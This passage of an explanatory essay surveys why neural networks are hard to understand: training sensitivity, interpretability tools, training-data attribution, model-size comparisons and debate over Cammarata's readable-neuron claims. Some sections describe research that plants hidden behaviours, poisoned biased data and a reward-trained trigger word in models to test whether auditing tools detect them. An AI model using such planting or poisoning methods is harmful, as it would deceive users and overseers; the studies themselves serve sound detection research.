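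They also traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including some for Texas and some for capitals. Across 50 such questions, changing the activity of just one neuron in most cases made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital. A random mixture of neurons would be unlikely to have such a specific effect, though they did not test one. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

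No activation function acts directly on the channels that carry information between layers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares individual channels with random directions by how much relevant information each carries. Channels carry slightly more in trained models, but almost no more in models with random weights, so most of the difference comes from training. Szegedy and colleagues' claim is therefore much closer to the truth for these channels than for the neurons of AlexNet. A channel that carries more information than a random direction may still mix several concepts.

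## Repeated training with one thing changed

Two networks of the same design can turn out differently because they started from different random weights, saw the examples in a different order or learned by a different method. Researchers can retrain a network with only one of these changed to measure how much it affects the result and how much of a training run was predictable.

### Why each update depends on all the weights

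Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the slope of the loss, in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope for one weight generally depends on the other weights. For example, a model with two layers of one weight each computes f(x) = w₂w₁x. If it trains on a single example with x = 1 and a correct output of 6, the slope of the squared error with respect to w₁ is −2 × (6 − w₁w₂) × w₂. When w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2, the slope is −16, and a step size of 0.05 raises w₁ to 1.8. If w₂ is −2 instead, the slope is 32, and the same example lowers w₁ to −0.6.

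Both weights change at every step, so each affects the other's next update. If both start at 0.1, they grow until each is about 2.45, the square root of 6. If both start at −0.1, they end at about −2.45. The small difference in starting weights produces final weights with opposite signs, but both models compute the same function, f(x) = 6x.

### Stein and Raidl's three sources of learning opacity

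Stein and Raidl argue that training shares three properties with complex systems in nature, and that each property makes learning harder to understand.

**Sensitivity to initialization.** In some systems, small differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Stein and Raidl's example is the logistic map, which biologists use to model how the size of a population in one generation affects its size in the next:

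xₙ₊₁ = r × xₙ × (1 − xₙ).

Here x is the population size on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the growth rate. With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten steps, while 0.52 gives 0.996.

Stein and Raidl think a neural network's exact starting weights matter less than its initialization scheme, the probability distribution the weights are drawn from. They cite experiments in Glorot and Bengio's *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). The experiments compared schemes that all used uniform distributions and differed only in those distributions' parameters. With one activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, test error differed by up to 12 percentage points between schemes.

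One reason is that the hyperbolic tangent saturates. It maps every input to a value between −1 and 1, and its slope falls from 1 at an input of 0 to about 0.01 at an input of 3, so training barely changes the weights of a neuron that starts with large inputs. In another experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned to classify images under one scheme but learned nothing under another. They conclude that even experts can seldom predict what a scheme will do and often choose one by guesswork.

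Training involves feedback, because the weights determine the slopes and the slopes then change the weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this is why researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how individual weights change in realistic networks. Researchers therefore generalise from experiments, which brings the usual statistical problems. Some experiments favour the result their designers hoped for, many concepts lack a precise definition, and some published findings have failed to replicate.

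**Sensitivity to data.** What a network learns depends on the order of its training examples as well as their content. In a 2009 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, networks were trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied shapes. How well they classified new images depended on when the switch took place. In a 2017 experiment, Koh and Liang imperceptibly altered a single training image, and after retraining, the network's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that accidental changes usually matter this much.

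Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data also prevents researchers from finding explanations that hold for many datasets. They know of no study that has tested this.

### A complete record without foresight

Engineers who keep the code, the data and the random seed know the exact starting weights and the exact rule for every update. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can't measure the atmosphere exactly, and a small error in their starting values can ruin a forecast. Stein and Raidl accept that the starting weights and update rules describe training with full accuracy, but they think researchers can't tell roughly how training will go without running the computation.

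People can explain an event that they could not have predicted. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw that its models would start mentioning goblins, but the staff later traced the habit to a reward signal. Engineers with a complete record of a training run can repeat it with one example removed and see what changes. For a large model, the main obstacle is that each test requires another expensive training run.

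Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because weakening or removing these three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless it is done by building interpretable algorithms from the start.

This conclusion seems too strong, because each property also occurs in systems that people understand well. The logistic map has an exact solution for r = 4: if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Each step doubles the angle, which explains why small differences grow. Linear regression has feedback, because the gradient for each weight depends on the model's current error and therefore on all the other weights. Mathematicians can still prove where training will end. The parameters of a Naive Bayes classifier depend entirely on its data, but anyone can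 check them by counting.

Therefore, none of the three properties is sufficient on its own for learning opacity, and neither is order-dependent training, contrary to Søgaard's conclusion. The properties could still cause opacity together, or in combination with size. Stein and Raidl's analogy with natural systems doesn't show which combination is responsible.

### Changing a single weight

Changing the starting weights themselves tests sensitivity more directly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this with a small image classifier. They copied the network at a chosen point in training, altered the copy slightly and then trained both versions on the same batches in the same order, so any difference between the finished networks must come from the alteration.

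They measured the difference mainly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. In the two-weight model above, the midpoint between (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45) is (0, 0), where the output is 0 and the loss is 6² = 36. The loss is zero at both ends, so the barrier is 36.

Altering one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same alterations had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, an alteration had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to produce any barrier.

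A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, as the two-weight model shows. Kwok and colleagues therefore checked whether the altered network had learned the same neurons as the original in a different order. Rearranging its neurons to match the original did not lower the barriers, and networks separated by higher barriers also had less similar internal activity. The two networks had probably learned different functions, though a better way of matching the neurons might still lower the barriers.

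This is stronger evidence of sensitivity than a comparison of initialization schemes, but the analogy with the logistic map fails on the rate of growth. In the logistic map, the gap between two nearby values doubles on average at each step until it is too large to keep growing, whereas in the networks neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially.

Engineers can also reduce the sensitivity without giving up gradient descent. Training was more stable when the network was wider and shallower, and when the step size increased more slowly at the start. Combining the two changes helped further but did not remove the barriers completely. These results count against Stein and Raidl's claim that damping such properties would fundamentally alter how networks learn. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether the more stable networks are easier to understand, and nobody has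 yet shown that they are.

### What stays the same from run to run

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 language model training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data. Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose loss suddenly jumped during training.

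The models agreed much less about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62%. Someone who knew the recipe could therefore predict a model's accuracy fairly well, but not which questions it would get wrong.

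Researchers have found a similar pattern inside the models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes striking similarities in the large-scale structure of four models trained with different seeds, though smaller details vary more. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, reports that the attention heads that do most to distinguish between senses of a word are in different layers depending on the seed. Random starting weights can also determine which features share a neuron, as in the toy networks that became polysemantic by accident.

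An account of what a particular attention head does may apply to only one model, while an account of the phases of learning is more likely to hold for another training run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models are available with only one seed, so researchers often can't check whether a finding holds across seeds.

### The same behaviour from different training methods

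Changing the training method can affect how easily researchers discover what a model has learned. Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 of these from two language models with about a billion parameters each. Some stated false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever the subject was military.

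The researchers instilled each behaviour in seven ways. Three basic methods used example conversations, documents that reflected the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers. They tried each method with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh way, meant to be more realistic, repeated a stage of the model's original training that uses pairs of answers, with some of the pairs altered to favour the behaviour.

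The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. Almost all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version made by the seventh method. Differences in how strongly the models showed the behaviour are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results.

They then applied four tools, mostly by comparing each model's internal activity with that of the model it came from:

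- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- Steering adds the difference in activity back into the model in exaggerated form, and an investigator (another language model) tries to guess the behaviour from the resulting text.
- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate internal activity into the words it favours.

| What changed | Effect on the tools' success |
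|---|---|
| Training method | Large, but the ranking of methods varied between behaviours |
| Source of the training data | Often large; tested on one behaviour |
| Mixing in unrelated data | Inconsistent |
| Starting model | Sometimes changed the ranking of methods |
| Order of the training data | Small; tested on one behaviour |

The more realistic method produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with every behaviour and both starting models. Models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were also harder to interpret, on average. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The rate was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned from pairs of answers, compared with 10.8% for the more realistic method. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual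 training texts leave obvious traces because their style is so unnatural, and that these traces don't carry over to a model trained by imitation.

The result for data order is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tried three orders only for the cake facts. The tools were generally bad at finding those facts, so the scores had little room to vary. The researchers also changed the order only in the final training of a model already trained on a large amount of text. Kwok and colleagues found that such models are usually far more stable than models trained from random weights, though more of this earlier training sometimes made language models less stable.

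These experiments measured whether particular tools found one behaviour, so a low score may reflect a weakness in the tool. They still provide good evidence that the course of training can affect inference opacity through the weights it produces, even when the behaviour is nearly the same. Szablewski and colleagues warn against assuming that results from one training method apply to models made in other ways, and recommend testing tools on models made by several methods and matched for the strength of the behaviour.

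### Tracing predictions to training examples

Training-data attribution is meant to reduce training opacity by estimating how a model's output would change if one example were removed from its training data. Retraining a large model for every example would take far too much compute, so most methods use gradients of the loss instead. In many of them, an example scores high if training on it would move the weights in a direction that also improves the prediction being explained.

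These scores can change when training is repeated. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples from the same class. One example scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second. Three common methods also gave inconsistent scores when the researchers shuffled the data with different seeds.

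Some of this variation would remain even with better estimates. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the actual effect of removing an example also varies with the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Attributions that differ between seeds may therefore both be correct, because the two models depended on different examples. An attribution can help explain one model's parameters even if it doesn't predict the result of training on the same data with another seed.

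Averaging over runs can hide important differences. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one data point from the training set always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but someone who plans to train only once would probably prefer to remove the first. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole range of results would change. In one of its tests, removing a single data point had only a modest effect on the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

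Panda and colleagues' method also takes this variation into account. They added biased instructions to the training data for a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it with three seeds. Their method's scores varied 64% less between seeds than those of a standard method. The highest-scoring fifth of the data contained more than 60% of the added instructions biased against Joe Biden, compared with 44% for the standard method.

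Attribution has proved less reliable in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small language model for responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced the behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers were therefore a cause of the behaviour.

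Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could distinguish answers containing "QZXBT" from other answers to the same prompt, after correcting for each answer's fluency. The main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 for the three seeds, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the second model generated a new set of answers, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was not clearly better than guessing. Using only one seed and one set of answers could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

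Attributions to groups of examples are somewhat more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measures how consistent attributions are across seeds and stages of training, using models for tabular data trained on artificial tasks. The most stable method scored 0.85 for individual tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them. For the least stable method, grouping raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

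In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 160 million parameters, changing either the starting weights or the data order. They measured how far each example moved a model towards its final weights, and compared the results across subject areas, such as science and literature, at different stages of training. The pattern was nearly the same with new starting weights and varied slightly more with a new data order. In a set of larger models, one run in which learning had failed showed a very different pattern. But this measure describes the movement of the weights as a whole, so a stable pattern across subjects doesn't show which texts led a model to give a particular answer.

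## Comparisons of finished models, large and small

Training a model the size of Kimi K3 costs too much to repeat fifty times to find out what makes it opaque. Researchers can instead compare existing models and check whether people find the large ones harder to understand. But finished models differ in many ways, so researchers can't attribute a difference in readability to size alone. Finding no difference can be more informative, since a very large model with readable neurons would show that size is not enough to make neurons unreadable.

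### Nine image networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It tested nine image networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random. A unit here is a neuron or a channel, which in an image network is one neuron applied at every position in the picture. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then said which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. About 30 people judged each unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

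The networks' accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences in people's scores between networks could have been due to chance. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the most recent designs, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have room to give each feature its own unit. The results don't support that idea, but they don't show that size makes units harder to interpret either. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet and a very different design, so a benefit from either size or design could have cancelled out harm from the other. The range of sizes was also narrow by current standards, since Kimi K3 is about 30,000 times as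 large as ConvNeXt-B.

The score of 80% also overstates how clear the units are. It came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also used images that were slightly less extreme, such as those at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Scores fell sharply, and a unit that was easy in the first version was not reliably easy in the second. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, which is only a small part of what it does.

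### From nine networks to 835

Paying people to judge every unit of even one network is expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program. It measures how similar each new image looks to the two sets of examples and estimates the chance that a person would choose correctly. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units.

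The program also correctly predicted how well people would do on untested units. The researchers chose the 42 units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, then recruited 236 people to judge them. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units. The same trade-off appeared within single networks as they trained. This is better evidence than the comparison between networks, because training changes what a network has learned but not its design or size. The result therefore points to learning rather than size as a reason for the decline in readability.

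Both studies depend on the two-choice task, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a serious flaw in it. Participants can choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the images that activate a unit least all show corn, the answer is probably the new image that doesn't look like corn.

To measure the effect, they replaced the nine most activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the original study, people had scored higher on ResNet-50 (83%) than on the transformer (80%). Subtracting these baselines reverses the order, leaving ResNet-50 with about 23 points and the transformer with about 26.

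The automatic score compares images with both sets of examples, so it can also succeed by elimination. A difference of a few points between two networks therefore means very little, whether people or the program measured it. The sharp fall on the harder task is more reliable because it comes from comparing each network with itself.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. After studying a feature, participants either clicked where they thought it appeared in a new image or described it in words. The features were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, not single neurons. The study covered six vision transformers, and 377 participants passed the quality checks.

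Five of the six models were versions of the same medium-sized design. One was trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images by other methods and can serve many purposes. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the model trained on labels scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. Size can't explain this gap, so the training method or data probably does.

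The sixth model was smaller and trained on labels, which allows a rough test of the effect of size. It scored 80 on the clicking task, lower than its larger counterpart, while the descriptions people wrote matched the images equally well for both. One pair of models can't establish a trend, but there is no sign here that a larger network has less readable features.

Unlike the study of 835 networks, this one found no relation between how capable a model was and how well people understood it. But it compared just six models, so it could have detected only a very strong relation. Features that responded to a small area of the image were easier to understand. People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding, since they felt most sure about DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

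### Language models of different sizes

Language models often come in families whose members share most of their design but differ in size. Comparing models within a family avoids some of the differences that made the image networks hard to compare.

One way to compare finished models is to count how many neurons matter for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) does this for 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, it keeps only the most active neurons, sets the rest to zero and finds how many it must keep to stop the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

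In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 1.33 million neurons and the smallest about 37,000, so the number needed still rose from 14,000 to 286,000. The other densely connected families followed the same pattern, though less steeply:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
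|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to explain a particular output, the number of neurons matters rather than the share, and by that measure larger models are harder to explain. However, the limit on the loss may exaggerate the increase. A rise of 2.9% is 0.087 if the original loss is 3 but 0.058 if it is 2, so larger models, which usually have lower losses, had to meet a stricter limit in absolute terms. The counts also don't show how easy each neuron is to understand.

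Larger models look less opaque when judged by their number of interpretable features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applied one type of sparse autoencoder to four language models and found 433 interpretable features in the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 14,022 in the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. That is 32 times as many features for 16 times as many parameters. However, the two models come from different families. The larger model also presumably represents many more things, so its 14,022 interpretable features could be a smaller share of its total than the 433 are of the smaller model's.

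Another approach is to train a series of models designed to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gave two kinds of language model a concept module meant to keep their internal representations understandable to people. As training computation rose about a thousandfold, all four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved. Model size and the amount of training both changed, so the improvement may not be due to size. The result still shows that these measures need not get worse as models grow, at least when the design includes such a module.

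### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata makes the boldest claims about finished models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. He works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability technology, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He proposes, as what he calls a working hypothesis, that most neurons were readable all along and that researchers, including himself, misread the best-known evidence against this.

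Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, had found many understandable neurons in it, such as a car detector that drew on detectors for wheels and windows. But neuron 4e:55 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that the two have in common, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. An article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how he reached this conclusion. Researchers often study a neuron by having a program adjust an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The network's training data contained so many cats and dogs that the program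 tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.

Cammarata's team kept the program close to the patterns of activity that real photographs produce. They also looked for the images that most suppressed the neuron. Flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the V-shaped spray from fireboats activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

This explanation is plausible, and the flames and fireboats are good evidence for it because they are neither cats nor cars. The round shapes are weaker evidence of how the network uses the neuron. InceptionV1 has ReLU activation functions, so a suppressed neuron outputs zero, and later layers get the same value from it for a wheel as for anything else that fails to activate it. "V shape" is also a broad description that many images fit to some degree. In a stricter test, people would use the description to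 predict the neuron's response to new images, including round-faced cats and unfamiliar V-shaped objects.

The other classic example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition, with the network storing the car among neurons meant for something else so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced the signal, disabled connections one at a time, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which include cars seen from the front. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

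Reinterpreting two of the best-known examples of superposition removes some of the evidence that persuaded researchers it occurs in real networks. It doesn't show that superposition is rare, because other examples may still hold.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, and as training continues it also comes to detect related things, which can then lead it to detect things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

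Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. If a network combines features merely because they rarely occur together, the combinations should look arbitrary. A chain of related steps should connect the things in each combination if neurons instead grow by extension.

Leiphone gives another example, in which a neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. But people are good at finding such chains, and with enough intermediate steps they could connect almost any two things. Researchers could check for this by asking judges to tell the real combinations from ones made by shuffling meanings between neurons. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence than inventing a chain afterwards, because the intermediate steps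 have to appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

Even a real chain may not make the finished model much easier to understand. If people need the training history to see why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, the chain reduces training opacity. But someone explaining an output still has to work out which of the neuron's meanings applies.

Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to Leiphone, he cut one layer of InceptionV1, called 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information can't bypass this layer, so it all had to pass through the ten neurons. They were still readable, but each covered a broader range of features. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine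 unrelated features, the ten neurons should have responded to unrelated features instead.

This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In the toy networks, a shortage of neurons led to superposition only when features were rare. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, so the theory predicts little superposition in a layer that detects them.

Cammarata's other experiment on size avoids this problem because it includes late layers, which deal with rarer things. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. If independent judges agree that the networks are readable, this would be strong evidence that neither having many parameters nor having too few neurons is enough to make an image network's neurons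 unreadable.

### Why the last layer became readable

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that the share of interpretable neurons is now 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. He thinks that the original design made the later layers "overflow", and that changes other engineers made to help deep layers learn also happened to make them readable.

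Because this comparison holds size and data fixed, it is much more informative than one between unrelated models. But the two verdicts are years apart, and the tools for studying neurons improved in the meantime. Better tools are unlikely to explain the whole change, because Cammarata finds that the original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it now. They do explain some of it, since by Leiphone's account they made many more of the original network's neurons explainable.

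It is harder to say which part of the design matters. Cammarata's opening summary describes the changes only collectively, as "ordinary improvements". Leiphone gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern design with more than 99% readable neurons in its last layer. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several respects, including its activation function and its skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. The figure of 99–100% therefore reflects the combined effect of all the changes. To find the cause, researchers would have to add the improvements to the original network one at a time, and then in combination in case they interact.

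The result also depends on who judged the neurons, because someone who expects a neuron to make sense may accept a looser description than a sceptic would. The raters in the SoLU experiment didn't know which model each neuron came from. Cammarata's summary mentions no such precaution and doesn't define "easily interpretable".

The 2023 comparison of nine networks also included ConvNeXt, which did slightly worse than the original GoogLeNet. The choice of units may explain part of the disagreement. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units throughout the network, from convolution and normalisation layers and from the outputs of skip-connection blocks. In ConvNeXt, no activation function acts directly on most of those units, and the rotation experiments suggest that such units are less likely to line up with a single concept. Cammarata's figure is for the last layer and was obtained with better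 tools. The flaw in the two-choice task could also have changed the networks' ranking.

### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The typical neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

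Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, treated the positive and negative values of each neuron as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3. The rise from 1.7% to 90% suggests that neurons in a large model can be much more readable than researchers had thought. It is not evidence that larger models are clearer, because the models, the tools and the standard of interpretability all changed between 2023 and 2026.

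Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a high score easier to reach. The smallest toy network stored two unrelated features in one neuron, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. An audit of poles would count these as two clean poles with one feature each, so the 90% figure doesn't rule out this kind of sharing.

The percentage also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the audit includes. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some responses that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat". The team's tool had missed this connection because it analyzed only earlier words. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise.

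A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported detailed measurements from Goodfire on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which only some groups of neurons process each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

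They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model, given a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is easy for a neuron about Colorado, for example, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder, and the image experiments showed how far scores can fall when the task gets slightly harder.

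A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

Tigges and colleagues' measurement understates how many neurons matter because, as inneratom-ai points out, they left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. The share is 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons seemed selective partly because the model had already sorted the tokens that reached them. The group hasn't yet checked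 whether this happens in Goodfire's model.

### Readable neurons and understood networks

Several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. *MIT Technology Review* reported their objections before Goodfire released its measurements, and *Media Monitor* summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

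Potts and Cammarata partly agree, since Cammarata also calls the essay a hypothesis, and the later measurements give it some support. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news had limits and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be true because they measure different things. A description of a neuron covers when it is active. Understanding the network also requires knowing how the neuron's output affects later layers, how attention moves information between tokens, and how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Hilton's organisation sets an especially demanding standard for this understanding, which its researchers have not yet met even for a network with 432 parameters.

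The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Even if 90% of them had a good description, a reader would still have to combine more than 257,000 descriptions, and nearly 29,000 neurons would have none. Many of the 286,000 may be irrelevant to a particular question, but even the question about a state capital that Arora and colleagues traced involved 257 influential neurons.

Readable neurons can be useful long before anyone understands the whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did the research for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* at Anthropic, so their support for the main claim comes from outside Goodfire. They also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. But they found that facts are spread over many neurons, so reading one neuron at a time would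 not reveal what a model knows.

In these tests, neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing these neurons' activity steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both of Goodfire's publications, returns to an older aim of the field, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody expected. A description based on ordinary text may fail in exactly the unusual situations where such behaviour appears. Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence that neurons can help here, because they enabled an auditor to find hidden behaviours in models after further training. Researchers had planted those behaviours themselves, however, and the auditor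 could compare each model with the version from before they did so.

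## Experiments with human readers

Researchers can take a linear model small enough to fit on one screen, such as one with eight inputs, and vary the number of inputs or how much of the arithmetic people see. If they assign readers to the versions at random, any difference between the groups is due to the change or to chance. Such experiments can separate three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting a model's output, following its advice when the advice is good, and noticing when it is wrong.

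### Predicting apartment prices

In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model with two inputs was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet, this gives $630,000. The model with eight inputs also used information such as the number of rooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

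The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. People who saw the arithmetic of the two-input model predicted its output best, and people who saw the arithmetic of the eight-input model did worst. The published statistics imply that the number of inputs made about four times as much difference when people could see the arithmetic as when they couldn't. They also imply that showing the arithmetic made predictions much better with two inputs and slightly worse with eight. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results.

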